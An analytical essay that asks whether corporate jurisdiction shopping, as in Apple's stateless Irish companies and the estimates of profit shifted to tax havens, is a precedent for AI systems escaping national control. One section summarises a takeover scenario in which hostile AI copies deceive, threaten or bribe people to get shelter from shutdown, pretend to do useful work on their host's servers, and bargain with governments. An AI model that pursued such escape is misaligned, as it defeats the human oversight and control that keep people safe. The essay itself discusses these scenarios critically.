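# Multinational firms' jurisdiction shopping as a precedent for AI systems escaping national control

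## How firms spread across borders, and why AI copies are compared with them

A multinational firm operates in several countries under common management. Because a country's law mostly stops at its border, the firm has some choice over which country's law applies to each part of its business. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing the country whose law, tax or regulator will apply to an activity because its rules suit the chooser. Firms have shopped for company law, tax rates, bank secrecy and lenient supervisors, and governments have responded with treaties, penalties and pressure on one another.

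Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this history as a precedent. Because an AI system is software, many copies of it can run in different countries at once. A government that wanted to restrict the system might be unable to reach the copies or their owners. Judging the precedent requires knowing how firms avoided national control. Under company law, a multinational firm is usually a group of separate companies.

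### One business, many legal persons

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and owe tax in its own name. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, affirmed that a company is a person separate from its shareholders, who therefore do not owe its debts. Lawyers call this separation the corporate veil. Around the same time, the US state of New Jersey began to let companies own shares in other companies, hoping to attract business from New York. This was an early case of charter competition, in which jurisdictions offer favourable company law to attract company registrations. The political economist Ronen Palan (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *Profit and Power*, traces the modern corporate group to these two changes together.

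Palan's *Voice, Exit… Arbitrage* (2024) describes how investors build a group of companies. They create a holding company, whose business is to own other companies. The holding company founds subsidiaries and keeps more than half the shares in each, which lets it choose each subsidiary's board of directors. The board then appoints the managers. Subsidiaries can found further subsidiaries in the same way. One management can therefore direct many companies, each subject to the law of the place where it is registered.

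Alder Holding, an invented company registered in Canada, owns three subsidiaries. Alder Works makes kettles in Vietnam, Alder Sales sells them in Germany, and Alder Brands, registered on an island with no corporate income tax, owns the trademark. Alder Sales buys a kettle from Alder Works for €20, spends €10 on shops and staff, and sells it for €50, which leaves a profit of €20. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, it owes Germany €6. If Alder Brands charges Alder Sales €18 per kettle to use the name, the German profit falls to €2 and the German tax to 60 cents. The €18 goes to the island untaxed, even though the group's kettles, workers and customers are all where they were before.

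This is profit shifting, which means moving taxable profit between affiliates of one firm, for tax reasons, without moving the activity that earned it. The island is a tax haven, a jurisdiction where foreign firms book profits far beyond their real activity there, at a low effective tax rate. The scheme is easy because a trademark is an intangible asset (property without physical form, such as a patent, licence or software), so a contract is enough to transfer it. Tax law limits the fee through the arm's length principle, which requires affiliates to charge each other what independent parties would. An auditor can look up the market price of steel, but nobody outside the group trades in the Alder name, so the firm and the German authorities could argue about the €18 for years.

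The same structure also limits the parent's liability. If a fire at the factory injures people, they can usually claim against Alder Works, which may own very little, but not against the parent.

Palan calls such schemes jurisdictional arbitrage, by which he means strategies that use gaps or inconsistencies in one country's law to get round the rules of another. They are a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means profiting from differences between two jurisdictions' rules. A firm that dislikes a rule can more conventionally lobby to change it, but lobbying is expensive, may fail, and also benefits competitors who paid nothing. It can also leave the country, but then it loses whatever drew it there. Arbitrage avoids these drawbacks because the firm can make and sell its goods where that is most profitable, and register the legal side of the transaction in a jurisdiction chosen for its rules.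 Each government knows that the group runs as one business, but Palan argues that it can directly regulate only the companies in its own territory. German auditors, for example, can examine Alder Sales but have little power over Alder Brands.

The extent of jurisdiction shopping is hard to measure. *Arbitrage power and the disappearing financialized firm* (Palan and Phillips, 2022) reports that the world's 100 largest non-financial groups averaged more than 700 subsidiaries each in 2018. A 1985 count, which Palan cites, found an average of 48 among the 1,000 largest US industrial corporations. The samples differ, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the growth. More importantly, subsidiary counts show little about motive. Palan grants that many subsidiaries exist for ordinary reasons such as local marketing or logistics, and he relies on case studies to show that others are used for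 arbitrage. The counts establish that large firms have the means for arbitrage on a great scale, but they don't measure how much control states have lost.

### Models, copies and a population of AIs

A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Large models run on accelerators, which are specialised chips such as Nvidia's GPUs. Each running copy is called an AI instance, and its operator may own the accelerators or rent them from a compute provider. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, describes how customers can already get OpenAI's models region by region through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Identical instances can therefore run in several countries at once. The survey mainly discusses how providers can use the same regional controls for the opposite purpose, to confine processing to chosen jurisdictions.

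AI models are much easier to copy than to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, but that most countries cannot run the most advanced systems because their data centres lack the chips.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built an argument on the number of copies in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. Earlier writers had mostly worried about a machine far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky asks what would follow if AI systems were only about as capable as people, able to do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. His answer depends on training being far more expensive than running. He supposes that it takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to train the first such system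 and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run one copy. Whoever trained it could then turn the same computing power over to copies:

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

He starts with 300 million years of work, which is 300 million copies working for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, until they numbered in the billions. He thinks a population of that size could defeat humanity if it were hostile and coordinated, even if it were no cleverer than humans.

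Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AI systems are hostile, setting aside why they might turn on people and asking only who would win. He also assumes the two cost figures, which he adapted from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. His running cost is a tenth of her central estimate. Substituting her estimate for that figure alone would cut the population to 30 million, though he notes that using her central figures throughout would raise the total.

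Karnofsky writes that if the threat became obvious, humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most servers stand. The AIs in his scenario therefore need an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers safe from shutdown, and he suggests several ways to get one. They could recruit people, through deception, threats or promises, to rent servers and buy land. The site would then "officially be human property", and the authorities might never notice it. They could stay on the servers of the company that runs them and pretend to do useful work. If they already operated enough drones and other military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government. They could also divide themselves among many sites.

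Very little of this is jurisdiction shopping. Hiding behind a human tenant or deceiving a server's owner works as well in one's own country as abroad. Only the deal with a government depends on one state being willing to shelter what others want to stop. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, rightly points out that the post leaves out the likely geopolitical context, which is the part of the scenario on which the history of firms and states has some bearing.

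### Offshore AI

In *Offshore*, Brian Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar at the University at Albany and former intelligence analyst, predicts that once countries regulate AI effectively, its owners will move it offshore, as the wealthy have done with money. He imagines a firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country with machine-written misinformation, though its home country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda runs the algorithm, which it licenses from a firm in Ireland. It buys training data from a country with weak privacy law and leases a data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

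Nussbaum also points to shipowners, many of whom register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. According to Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, ships registered in just four places (Liberia, Panama, Hong Kong and the Marshall Islands) make up more than half of global cargo capacity at sea. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can do this with ships, which are large and easy to track, software will be even harder to control. He expects governments to respond as they have to money laundering, by making large technology companies police their customers and setting up cross-border task forces, but he warns that this may not work very well.

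The weak point in his example is the customer. The misinformation is for sale to a political party, and both the party and the voters are in the country that holds the election. Its courts can prosecute the buyer wherever the data centre is. A state can also base its rules on where a system has effects, regardless of where the provider is located. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act can bind providers anywhere if their systems affect the EU market. This power to apply a state's law to conduct outside its territory is called extraterritorial reach. In *AI regulation*, the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri includes it as a move in a simple game in which a government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. Nussbaum's forecast covers the first two moves in detail and the third less fully.

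Some of those who predict that AI will move offshore have an interest in being believed. Human Progress uses the decline of the US shipping registry to argue against licensing AI in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but a firm's threat to leave is weak evidence that it can.

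Nussbaum writes about human owners who evade rules, while Karnofsky writes about AI systems that act for themselves. An owner already has a legal identity, a bank account and the right to register a company in Bermuda. An AI system has to borrow these from a person or a company unless a state grants them, and a bill in Argentina for companies run by AI raises that possibility. However, the police can arrest an owner but not an AI system. Evidence that owners can evade rules may therefore not be evidence that AI systems can.

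### The analogy as an argument

Stripped down, the comparison has three steps:

1. Firms escaped the control of single states by spreading across countries.
2. Copies of an AI system can spread across countries more easily than firms can.
3. So copies of an AI system, or their owners, would escape the control of single states too.

The conclusion follows only if firms escaped national control because spreading was easy. Alder Brands can collect its €18 only because German law recognises an island company as the owner of a trademark and lets Alder Sales deduct the fee. If firms escaped because states recognised their foreign companies and chose not to examine who was behind them, then faster copying gives AI systems less of an advantage than it seems to.

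The cases about firms test the first step. Apple's Irish companies and the worldwide totals of profit in tax havens show how far the escape went, and the firms' continued presence in large markets shows what they could not take with them. The other cases test whether an escape lasted once states reacted: Pfizer's planned merger with Allergan, the global minimum tax, the Swiss bank UBS, the blacklists of uncooperative countries, and the US actions against BNP Paribas and Binance. Whether AI copies spread more easily depends on where accelerators are and who controls them. Argentina's bill, which concerns legal recognition, and the comparison between the speed of AI and the speed of law test the missing premise.

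The firms' cases can be compared by asking four questions about each, including what moved and what stayed behind. In the Alder group, the ownership of a trademark moved, along with €18 of profit per kettle. The factory, the shops, the customers and the managers in Canada stayed behind.

Germany could still refuse to let Alder Sales deduct the fee, and Canada could still tax the parent on the island's profits. A third country might also have power over the group if the group depended on a chokepoint there. A chokepoint is a service or good that many actors need and few suppliers control, so that cutting it off compels obedience. Access to dollar payments is the usual example.

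The time taken for an effective response runs from when firms began using the route to when they changed their behavior. The date of a new law is a poor substitute for that end point, since firms may carry on as before for years after it passes.

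## Apple in Ireland

Alder's €18 ended up on an island with no corporate income tax, but Apple did not need such an island. Until 2014, it booked most of its profit from outside the Americas in companies that were registered in Ireland but not resident for tax in any country. The fullest public account of how this worked is *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1283* (2017), which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted on 30 August 2016 after more than three years of correspondence with Irish officials and Apple.

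### Resident nowhere

Apple Inc., the parent in California, owned a chain of Irish companies. Apple Sales International (ASI), at the bottom of the chain, bought finished products from manufacturers and sold them in Europe, the Middle East, India, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Apple Operations Europe (AOE), which assembled computers in Ireland, owned ASI. A holding company, Apple Operations International (AOI), owned AOE.

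A country usually taxes resident companies on their worldwide profit and foreign companies only on what they earn locally, so a company's tax depends heavily on where it is resident. US law bases residence on the place of incorporation. Irish law normally treated a company as resident if it was incorporated in Ireland or managed from there. Until 2015, however, it made an exception for some companies that traded in Ireland but were managed abroad. The exception covered companies whose ultimate owner lived in a country that had a tax treaty with Ireland, even if the companies were not resident anywhere else.

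ASI and AOE fitted the exception. US law treated them as Irish because Apple had incorporated them in Ireland, but Irish law treated them as foreign because Apple ran them from California. The European Commission described them as "stateless" for tax purposes. Other firms needed a third country to get a similar result. Palan recounts that Google put patents and trademarks into a company registered in Ireland but domiciled in Bermuda, which has no corporate income tax.

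Although ASI was stateless, it still owed Irish tax on the profit of its Irish branch, as did any non-resident company with a branch there. Its tax bill therefore depended on its total profit and on how much of that profit belonged to the branch.

### How the profit reached ASI

Apple's profit comes largely from designs, software and a brand that its staff develop in California. The Irish companies got the right to profit from them through a cost-sharing agreement. Affiliates that sign such an agreement divide the world into territories. Each pays part of the shared research costs and keeps whatever the results earn in its territory.

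Apple Inc. signed the first version of the cost-sharing agreement with Apple Operations Europe (AOE) in December 1980, and Apple Sales International (ASI) joined in 1999. Apple Inc. kept the economic rights for the Americas and legal title to all the intellectual property. AOE and ASI received the economic rights for the rest of the world in return for paying a share of the research costs equal to their share of worldwide sales. AOE paid nothing for the technology that Apple already had in 1980.

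In 2011 Apple spent $3.9 billion on development under the agreement, of which ASI paid $2.2 billion. ASI made a pre-tax profit of $22.1 billion that year. Some of that profit came from earlier years' research, so the two figures do not give a rate of return. Still, Apple seems very unlikely to have offered an outsider a share in its research on these terms.

The rights were useful to ASI only if it was also the seller. Apple therefore arranged its contracts so that customers across Europe bought from ASI, which declared no taxable presence in the countries where they lived. The European Commission never challenged this arrangement in its case. It said that almost none of the profit was taxed because Apple chose to record all its EU sales in Ireland, but that EU state aid rules did not cover that choice.

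Once the profit was in ASI, Apple divided that company on paper into an Irish branch and a "head office". The branch had all the staff, the equivalent of 1,660 full-time employees in September 2011. The head office had no staff or premises and was not in any country. The only sign of it was its board of directors, most of whom worked for Apple Inc. in the United States. Between January 2009 and September 2011 the board met 16 times, mostly to pay dividends to AOE, and otherwise to approve accounts, appoint directors and decide who could operate the bank accounts. The first mention of intellectual property in the board minutes Apple gave the Commission dates from August 2013, 33 years after the first cost-sharing agreement.

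Apple assigned nearly all of ASI's profit to this head office. Its justification depended on how tax authorities divide profit within a business.

### Transfer pricing and the unique patent

Transfer pricing means setting prices, such as Alder's €18 fee, for transactions between companies in the same group. Under the arm's length principle, these companies must trade with each other as unrelated companies would. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put the principle into its model tax treaty and publishes guidelines on how to apply it.

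The most direct method is to find a similar sale between unrelated companies and use its price. This is difficult for a patent that no other company has, as it is for the Alder trademark, and the amounts at stake can be large.

Suppose a product earns 100 in a country that taxes profit at 25 per cent. The local seller pays a royalty of 80 to an affiliate in a tax haven with a zero rate, and deducts the royalty from its taxable profit.

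$$\text{Tax without the royalty: } 100 \times 0.25 = 25$$

$$\text{Tax with the royalty: } (100 - 80) \times 0.25 + 80 \times 0 = 5$$

The royalty saves the group 20 in tax. The sales country can recover some of this with a withholding tax, which the payer deducts from the royalty before sending it abroad. A rate of 10 per cent would bring in another 8 and raise the total tax to 13.

A stranger would not necessarily have paid 80. Suppose the seller could make 10 by using its shops and staff to sell an ordinary product. It would then pay up to 90 for the patent, since at that price it would be no worse off. The owner, if it had no other use for the patent in that country, would accept anything above zero. Two strangers might agree on 80, but they might also agree on 40, and then the tax would be 15. Under the principle, the tax inspector looks for the price that strangers would have agreed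 on, but no such price exists, because a firm with a unique and valuable patent rarely licenses it to a competitor.

Tax advisers often avoid this problem by pricing the other side of the deal. They take the affiliate with the simpler job, such as distribution, and assign it the profit that independent distributors earn. The remaining profit goes to whoever holds the patent. This method can give a fair return for distribution, but it assumes that the patent holder deserves the rest, even if the holder is a company that exists mainly on paper.

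Dividing profit between a head office and its branch is harder still, because they are one company and cannot sign contracts with each other. In 2010 the OECD set out an approach that treats the branch as if it were a separate firm and looks at what people in each part do. An asset belongs to the part where people make the important decisions about it. Neither part of ASI met this test for Apple's designs. The head office had no staff, and the branch's staff handled orders, deliveries and repairs. The people who made the decisions about the designs worked for Apple Inc., a different company.

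### The rulings of 1991 and 2007

Irish Revenue, the country's tax authority, settled the matter in a 1991 tax ruling for Apple, long before the OECD published its answer. In a tax ruling, an authority tells a firm in advance how it will apply the law to the firm's affairs. The European Commission's decision includes the notes of the meetings that led to Apple's ruling.

Apple's adviser told the Irish officials in November 1990 that the company was the largest employer in the Cork area. He produced accounts in which the Irish branch of AOE (then called Apple Computer Ltd) had made $270 million on sales of $751 million. He argued that this profit came from technology, marketing and manufacturing, that only the manufacturing belonged to Ireland, and that the taxable profit should be $30–40 million. When the officials asked what the figure was based on, he admitted it had "no scientific basis".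 They eventually agreed to set the taxable profit at 65 per cent of the branch's operating costs up to a threshold of $60–70 million, and 20 per cent of costs above it so as not to discourage expansion.

The formula for ASI was a side issue at the same meeting. The adviser suggested a mark-up of 10 per cent of costs for a new company that would only buy raw materials, and the officials accepted 12.5 per cent. That company became ASI, which by 2011 had sales of $47 billion. A second ruling, in 2007, kept the same approach, with a rate somewhere between 10 and 15 per cent. Apple's adviser proposed it in a letter on 16 May, and Irish Revenue agreed on 23 May. Neither ruling was based on a study of what comparable firms earned.

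In the earlier example, suppose ASI makes the 100 and its branch spends 8 on staff and logistics. The branch's taxable profit, set at 12.5 per cent of its costs, is 1. Ireland's corporation tax, also 12.5 per cent, is therefore 0.125. No royalty is necessary because the other 99 stays within ASI and belongs to its head office.

ASI's tax barely changed when sales of its products grew rapidly, because the formula was tied to costs. The figures, in millions of dollars, come from the accounts that the European Commission published. The last column is tax divided by profit.

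| Year | Sales | Profit before tax | Tax | Tax as share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1,682 | 165 | 2.1 | 1.3% |
| 2005 | 4,068 | 725 | 3.9 | 0.54% |
| 2007 | 6,951 | 1,844 | 8.9 | 0.48% |
| 2009 | 15,404 | 5,662 | 3.7 | 0.07% |
| 2011 | 47,281 | 22,134 | 9.9 | 0.04% |

At the standard Irish rate, ASI would have owed about $230 million for 2007 alone. SCL's *Apple, Tax and State Aid* reports the Commission's calculation that its effective tax rate fell from 1 per cent in 2003 to 0.005 per cent in 2014.

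### The hearing and the Commission's order

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations brought the structure to wide public attention on 21 May 2013, at a hearing titled *Offshore Profit Shifting and the U.S. Tax Code*. Its staff had found that AOI, the holding company, had filed no corporate tax return with any national government for five years. Between 2009 and 2012, AOI had income of $30 billion and ASI $74 billion, according to subcommittee figures cited by Palan. The two sums overlap because ASI's dividends went up the ownership chain to AOI.

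Three weeks after the hearing, on 12 June, the Commission asked Ireland for its tax rulings on Apple. The Commission had no general power over Irish tax rates, but EU law forbids state aid, which is favouring particular firms in a way that distorts competition, and a tax ruling can count as state aid. In August 2016 the Commission decided that the two rulings were illegal aid and put the unpaid tax for 2003 to 2014 at up to €13 billion plus interest. It could not order recovery for earlier years because the law limits recovery to the ten years before its first request for information.

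It reasoned that ASI and AOE did nothing outside their Irish branches. The work of Apple Inc.'s employees could not count as the head offices' work, because those employees worked for another company. The head offices therefore could not have managed the rights to Apple's designs, so the rights and the profit from them had to belong to the branches.

Ireland replied that this reasoning was economically wrong, because Apple's Cork staff had not designed the iPhone. It added that Irish law taxed a foreign company only on the profit its Irish branch had earned. It said that much of ASI's income had gone untaxed because national tax systems did not match, and that state aid rules could not fix the mismatch. It also objected to the Commission's use of the arm's length principle, which Irish law first recognised in 2010, after both rulings, and then only between companies, not between a branch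 and its head office. Ireland denied favouritism, saying that it had treated other non-resident companies the same way, and reported nine cases in which it had issued rulings on their branch profits.

Apple's advisers added a study of what independent distributors earned. The median firm had a gross profit of €1.17 for every euro of operating expenses in 2009–2011, and the middle half of the firms ranged from €1.06 to €1.40. A mark-up of 12.5 per cent corresponds to about €1.13, which is within that range. The study is reasonable evidence that Apple paid its Cork operation properly for logistics. It does not help to decide who should pay tax on the remaining billions in profit, because the firms studied did not sell a product comparable to the iPhone.

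Apple also argued, fairly, that the United States would eventually tax the profit. US law at the time let companies postpone tax on most foreign business profit until they brought it home, which Apple had not done. Still, Apple conveniently maintained in Ireland that the profit came from work in California, while for US tax purposes the cost-sharing agreement had assigned the same profit to Irish companies.

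### Eight years in court

The decision ordered Ireland to collect the money from ASI and AOE, with compound interest from the date of the aid. Ireland did not want the money, and both it and Apple challenged the decision in court. A country that attracts firms with predictable tax treatment has reason to defend its past rulings, even when losing would bring it €13 billion. The European Commission's *State aid* (2017) records that Ireland had still not collected the money more than a year after the decision, and that on 4 October 2017 the Commission announced it was taking the country to the EU's highest court. In 2018 Apple paid about €14.3 billion, including interest, into a blocked account, to be held there until the judges decided.

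On 15 July 2020 the General Court, the lower of the European Union's two courts, annulled the Commission's decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020). The judges criticised Ireland's tax rulings as incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and they accepted that the arm's length principle could serve as a test. But they held that the Commission had not proved its case. It had shown that the head offices did not manage the intellectual property and, in the judges' view, had wrongly inferred from this that the branches did.

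The higher court, the Court of Justice, reversed that ruling on 10 September 2024 and gave final judgment upholding the Commission's order. It found that the Commission had examined what the branches did as well as the head offices' lack of staff and premises. It also held that Apple Inc.'s activities were irrelevant, because the comparison was between the branch and the head office of the same company. The money in the blocked account went to Ireland.

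This victory may not extend far. In 2022 the same court struck down a similar order over Luxembourg's tax treatment of Fiat, because the Commission had applied a version of the arm's length principle that was not in Luxembourg's law. State aid rules can undo a special favour to one firm, but they are much harder to use against a country that offers every firm the same low tax.

### The structure that followed

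Long before the courts had finished, Ireland changed its law so that from 1 January 2015 a company incorporated there had to be tax resident somewhere. That could still be another country, and existing companies that used this option, such as Google's Irish company resident in Bermuda, had until the end of 2020 to stop. The charity Oxfam complained to the Commission that six years was much too long.

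The European Commission found that in December 2014 the board of Apple Sales International chose a country of tax residence different from the one it had proposed earlier. The published decision omits both countries' names. Files leaked from the law firm Appleby, which newspapers reported on in November 2017, indicated that the board chose Jersey, which charges most companies no tax on their profits. Apple said that the change had not reduced its tax payments in any country.

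The economic rights to the designs went to Ireland itself. In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that the country's GDP had grown by 26.3 per cent in 2015, a figure economists ridiculed. The office said some multinational firms had moved assets, including intangible ones, to Ireland, but confidentiality rules kept it from naming them. Economists who compared the data with company accounts attributed much of the jump to Apple. When an Irish-resident company owns the rights to a phone's design, national accounts record the profit as Irish production, even if nobody in Ireland has done any extra work. The office later introduced a measure of national income that leaves out much of this effect.

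The move made the profit subject to Ireland's normal 12.5 per cent tax, but with a large deduction. A company that bought intangible assets could subtract their price, over a number of years, from the profit those assets earned. For assets bought between the start of 2015 and October 2017, the deduction could cover all of that profit. A group could therefore lower its Irish tax by selling its own intangible assets to its Irish subsidiary at a high price.

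### What moved and who could reach it

Apple transferred a set of economic rights, first in 1980 through an agreement within the group and again around 2015. The profit from non-American sales moved with them.

Almost everything else stayed where it was. The engineers and executives remained in California, and Apple Inc. kept legal title to its designs. More than 80 per cent of the sales to outside buyers in 2014 still came from within the EU. Apple's foreign subsidiaries held $186.9 billion in cash and securities in September 2015, but an Apple company in the United States, Braeburn Capital, managed the investments of ASI and AOE.

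Several governments could therefore still tax the profit. Italy's tax authority charged ASI corporation tax after deciding that it had a taxable presence there from 2009 to 2012. Another country, which the European Commission did not name, treated a fee to ASI as a royalty and imposed a withholding tax. The Commission acted against Apple by giving orders to Ireland. The largest claim came from the United States, which in December 2017 imposed a one-time tax on the accumulated foreign profits of its companies. Apple estimated its share at $38 billion, which covered profits from all its foreign operations. The United States could collect this tax without another government's help because Apple's parent company had remained in the country.

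An effective response took 24 years, from the 1991 ruling to the end of the stateless structure in 2015. For most of that time, the public did not know of the arrangement. The structure ended a year and a half after the Senate hearing, but the back taxes did not reach the Irish treasury until eleven years after it. The 24-year figure may understate the delay, since the deduction for intangible assets let firms keep sheltering much of the same profit after 2015.

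## How much corporate profit is booked in tax havens

Apple's Irish companies were exceptionally large, so they are a poor guide to how much profit multinational firms shift in general. No authority sees firms' accounts in every country, and firms do not label profit as shifted, so economists must infer the amount from where firms report profits and where they pay wages.

The main estimates are shares of foreign profits, which are the profits companies book outside their headquarters country. Apple's profits in Germany and Ireland count as foreign, but its profits in the United States don't, and neither do those of a German company that operates only in Germany. Foreign profits made up about 17 per cent of the world's corporate profits in 2023, so even a large share of foreign profits is a much smaller share of all corporate profits.

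### Profits per dollar of wages

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) uses statistics that record the wages and profits of foreign-owned firms separately from those of local firms. For each country, it divides each group's pre-tax profits by its wages. By this measure, foreign firms in high-tax countries usually look slightly less profitable than local ones. In Britain in 2015, foreign firms made 26 cents of profit per dollar of wages, while local firms made 48 cents.

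Ireland looks completely different. Foreign firms there booked about $8 of profit per dollar of wages in 2015, and local firms about 50 cents. The method assumes that, without profit shifting, foreign firms would have had the same ratio as local ones:

$$\text{shifted profit} = (\text{foreign ratio} - \text{local ratio}) \times \text{wages paid by foreign firms}$$

For every $100 of wages that foreign firms paid in Ireland, they booked $800 of profit, and the method counts $750 of it as shifted:

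$$(8 - 0.5) \times \$100 = \$750$$

The local ratio is somewhat uncertain, since Tørsløv and colleagues also give it as 0.68, but using that figure would only lower the $750 to $732. They estimate that firms shifted $106 billion into Ireland in 2015, and $616 billion, or 36 per cent of foreign profits, into 41 havens in total.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that using more machinery does not change a firm's ratio of profits to wages, so foreign firms would not have a higher ratio just because they use more of it. The second is that foreign and local firms face equally strong competition. The third is that local firms' profits include no shifted profit, although some local firms are multinationals headquartered in the haven.

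None of these is exactly true, so the authors varied them, along with their corrections to the havens' statistics.

| Change to the method | Profit shifted in 2015, $ billion |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 616 |
| Machines replace workers more easily | 586 |
| Machines replace workers less easily | 663 |
| Foreign firms would earn 45 cents more per dollar of wages anyway | 506 |
| Multinationals based in havens also shift profit there | 693 |
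| No corrections to the havens' own statistics | 507 |
| All the changes that lower the total | 369 |
| All the changes that raise it | 740 |

The last two rows correspond to 22 and 43 per cent of foreign profits. A check using separate data added up the royalties, fees and interest flowing into havens beyond what would be expected for economies of that size. The total was $646 billion, which is good evidence that the main estimate is about the right size.

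### The series from 1975 to 2023

*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman, 2026) extends the estimates back to 1975 and forward to 2023. It puts the profit shifted in 2023 at $1,038 billion, or 34 per cent of foreign profits. The paper's text gives the shifted share of all corporate profit as about 7 per cent, but the totals in its table give 5.9 per cent. Governments lost $267 billion in tax, equal to 7.6 per cent of the corporate tax they collected.

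The share of foreign profits shifted to tax havens rose from 4 per cent in 1975 to 11 per cent in 1980 and 22 per cent in 1998. It stayed at around 20 per cent in the 2000s, then jumped from 22 per cent in 2010 to 36 per cent in 2015. Gidron and colleagues suggest that the growth of large US technology firms may explain the jump. The early rise cost governments little because foreign profits were still small, at about 4 per cent of all corporate profit in 1992.

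The figures before 2015 are much less certain than the later ones because most countries lack the necessary statistics for those years. The United States, however, has long surveyed its firms' foreign affiliates. The earlier figures are therefore based on two assumptions. The first is that the profit shifted by all the world's firms grew at the same rate as the profit shifted by US firms. The second is that total foreign profits followed the international investment income recorded by the International Monetary Fund.

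The first assumption is that the US share of shifted profit stayed constant at about half, but the measured share fell from 43 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in 2023. If US firms began shifting profit earlier than others, the older totals are too high. The authors calculate a lower bound by assuming that only US firms shifted profit before 2015, and they still find a large rise. The long upward trend is therefore fairly reliable, but the figures for individual early years are not.

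### The fall in US firms' share

The shifted share peaked at 37 per cent in 2016. The fall since then is easier to interpret with US firms separated from the rest, as in these estimates by Gidron and colleagues of the percentage of foreign profits shifted:

| Firms | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 31 | 31 | 34 |
| US | 46 | 51 | 48 | 51 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
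| Non-US | 31 | 27 | 31 | 29 | 27 | 29 | 31 |

Gidron and colleagues attribute the whole decline since 2018 to US firms and note that other firms shifted a larger share in 2023 than in 2018. That increase depends on the starting year, because the non-US share was 31 per cent in both 2015 and 2023. In dollars, firms overall shifted 69 per cent more in 2023 than in 2015, and the percentage they shifted fell only because their foreign profits grew even faster.

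An obvious possible cause is the US Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in December 2017. It cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and introduced a minimum tax on some lightly taxed foreign income. Both changes reduced the gain from shifting profits abroad. But the law also exempted most other foreign profits from US tax, which made shifting more attractive.

*Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman, 2025) looks for the law's effect in four data sets. One consists of country-by-country reports, in which large multinationals tell tax authorities how much profit they book in each jurisdiction. US authorities have published totals from these reports since the 2016 tax year, for US groups with annual revenue above $850 million. Some groups included dividends from their own subsidiaries, which counts the same profit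 more than once, so the paper scales the reported profits down to match totals estimated mainly from companies' public accounts.

"Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting by US Multinational Companies?" estimates that US firms booked about half of their foreign profits in havens throughout 2015–2020. This estimate includes profit from real activity in the havens, so it should be somewhat higher than an estimate of shifted profit alone. The share of US corporate profits booked abroad fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after the 2017 act, to about 27 per cent. A few large firms drove the change. Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Qualcomm and Nike each cut the foreign share of their profits by more than 20 points, and the paper links these cuts to intellectual property that the firms moved back to the United States.

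Their data stop just before the main fall in the 2026 series. US firms shifted 51 per cent of their foreign profits in both 2018 and 2020, and the large drop came only in 2021, three years after the law took effect. Moving patents takes time, so the law may be the cause. But 2020 was also the last year Ireland let subsidiaries such as Google's stay resident in Bermuda, and the profit shifted to Bermuda fell from $74 billion in 2019 to $28 billion in 2021. Gidron and colleagues add that firms may have been preparing for the global minimum tax, which governments agreed in 2021. They call the comparison of US firms with others provisional and do not claim to have shown causation.

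They point out that the shifted share would have passed 40 per cent by 2023 if it had kept rising as it did from 1982 to 2015. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, since the rise might have slowed anyway.

The US tax loss is an even worse guide to firms' behavior. Profit shifted out of the country rose from $143 billion in 2015 to $176 billion in 2023, but the tax loss fell from 14 per cent of US corporate tax revenue to 7 per cent, because the government lost less on each shifted dollar after the 2017 cut in the corporate tax rate.

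### Double counting

The most serious technical objection concerns companies that own other companies. *Double counting accounting* (Blouin and Robinson, 2020) gives the example of a US parent that owns a Dutch company, which owns a German one. The Dutch company earns $45 from its own business and the German company earns $280, so the group's foreign profit is $325.

In its surveys, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis requires the Dutch company to include its subsidiary's profit in its own net income, so it reports $325, and the German company also reports its $280. A researcher who adds up net income gets $605, more than half in the Netherlands. The error grows with each further layer of ownership, and it makes havens look more important than they are because firms often put their holding companies there. In 2016, US firms' foreign affiliates reported $1,016 billion in net income, of which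 $681 billion was income from other affiliates.

Correcting for double-counted income can greatly reduce estimates of profit shifting. The economist Kimberly Clausing estimated that profit shifting cost the United States between 30 and 45 per cent of its corporate tax revenue in 2012. Blouin and Robinson repeated her calculations without the duplicated income and got 4–8 per cent. They also recalculated Zucman's earlier estimate that US firms booked about 55 per cent of their foreign profits in six havens in 2013, and got 35 per cent.

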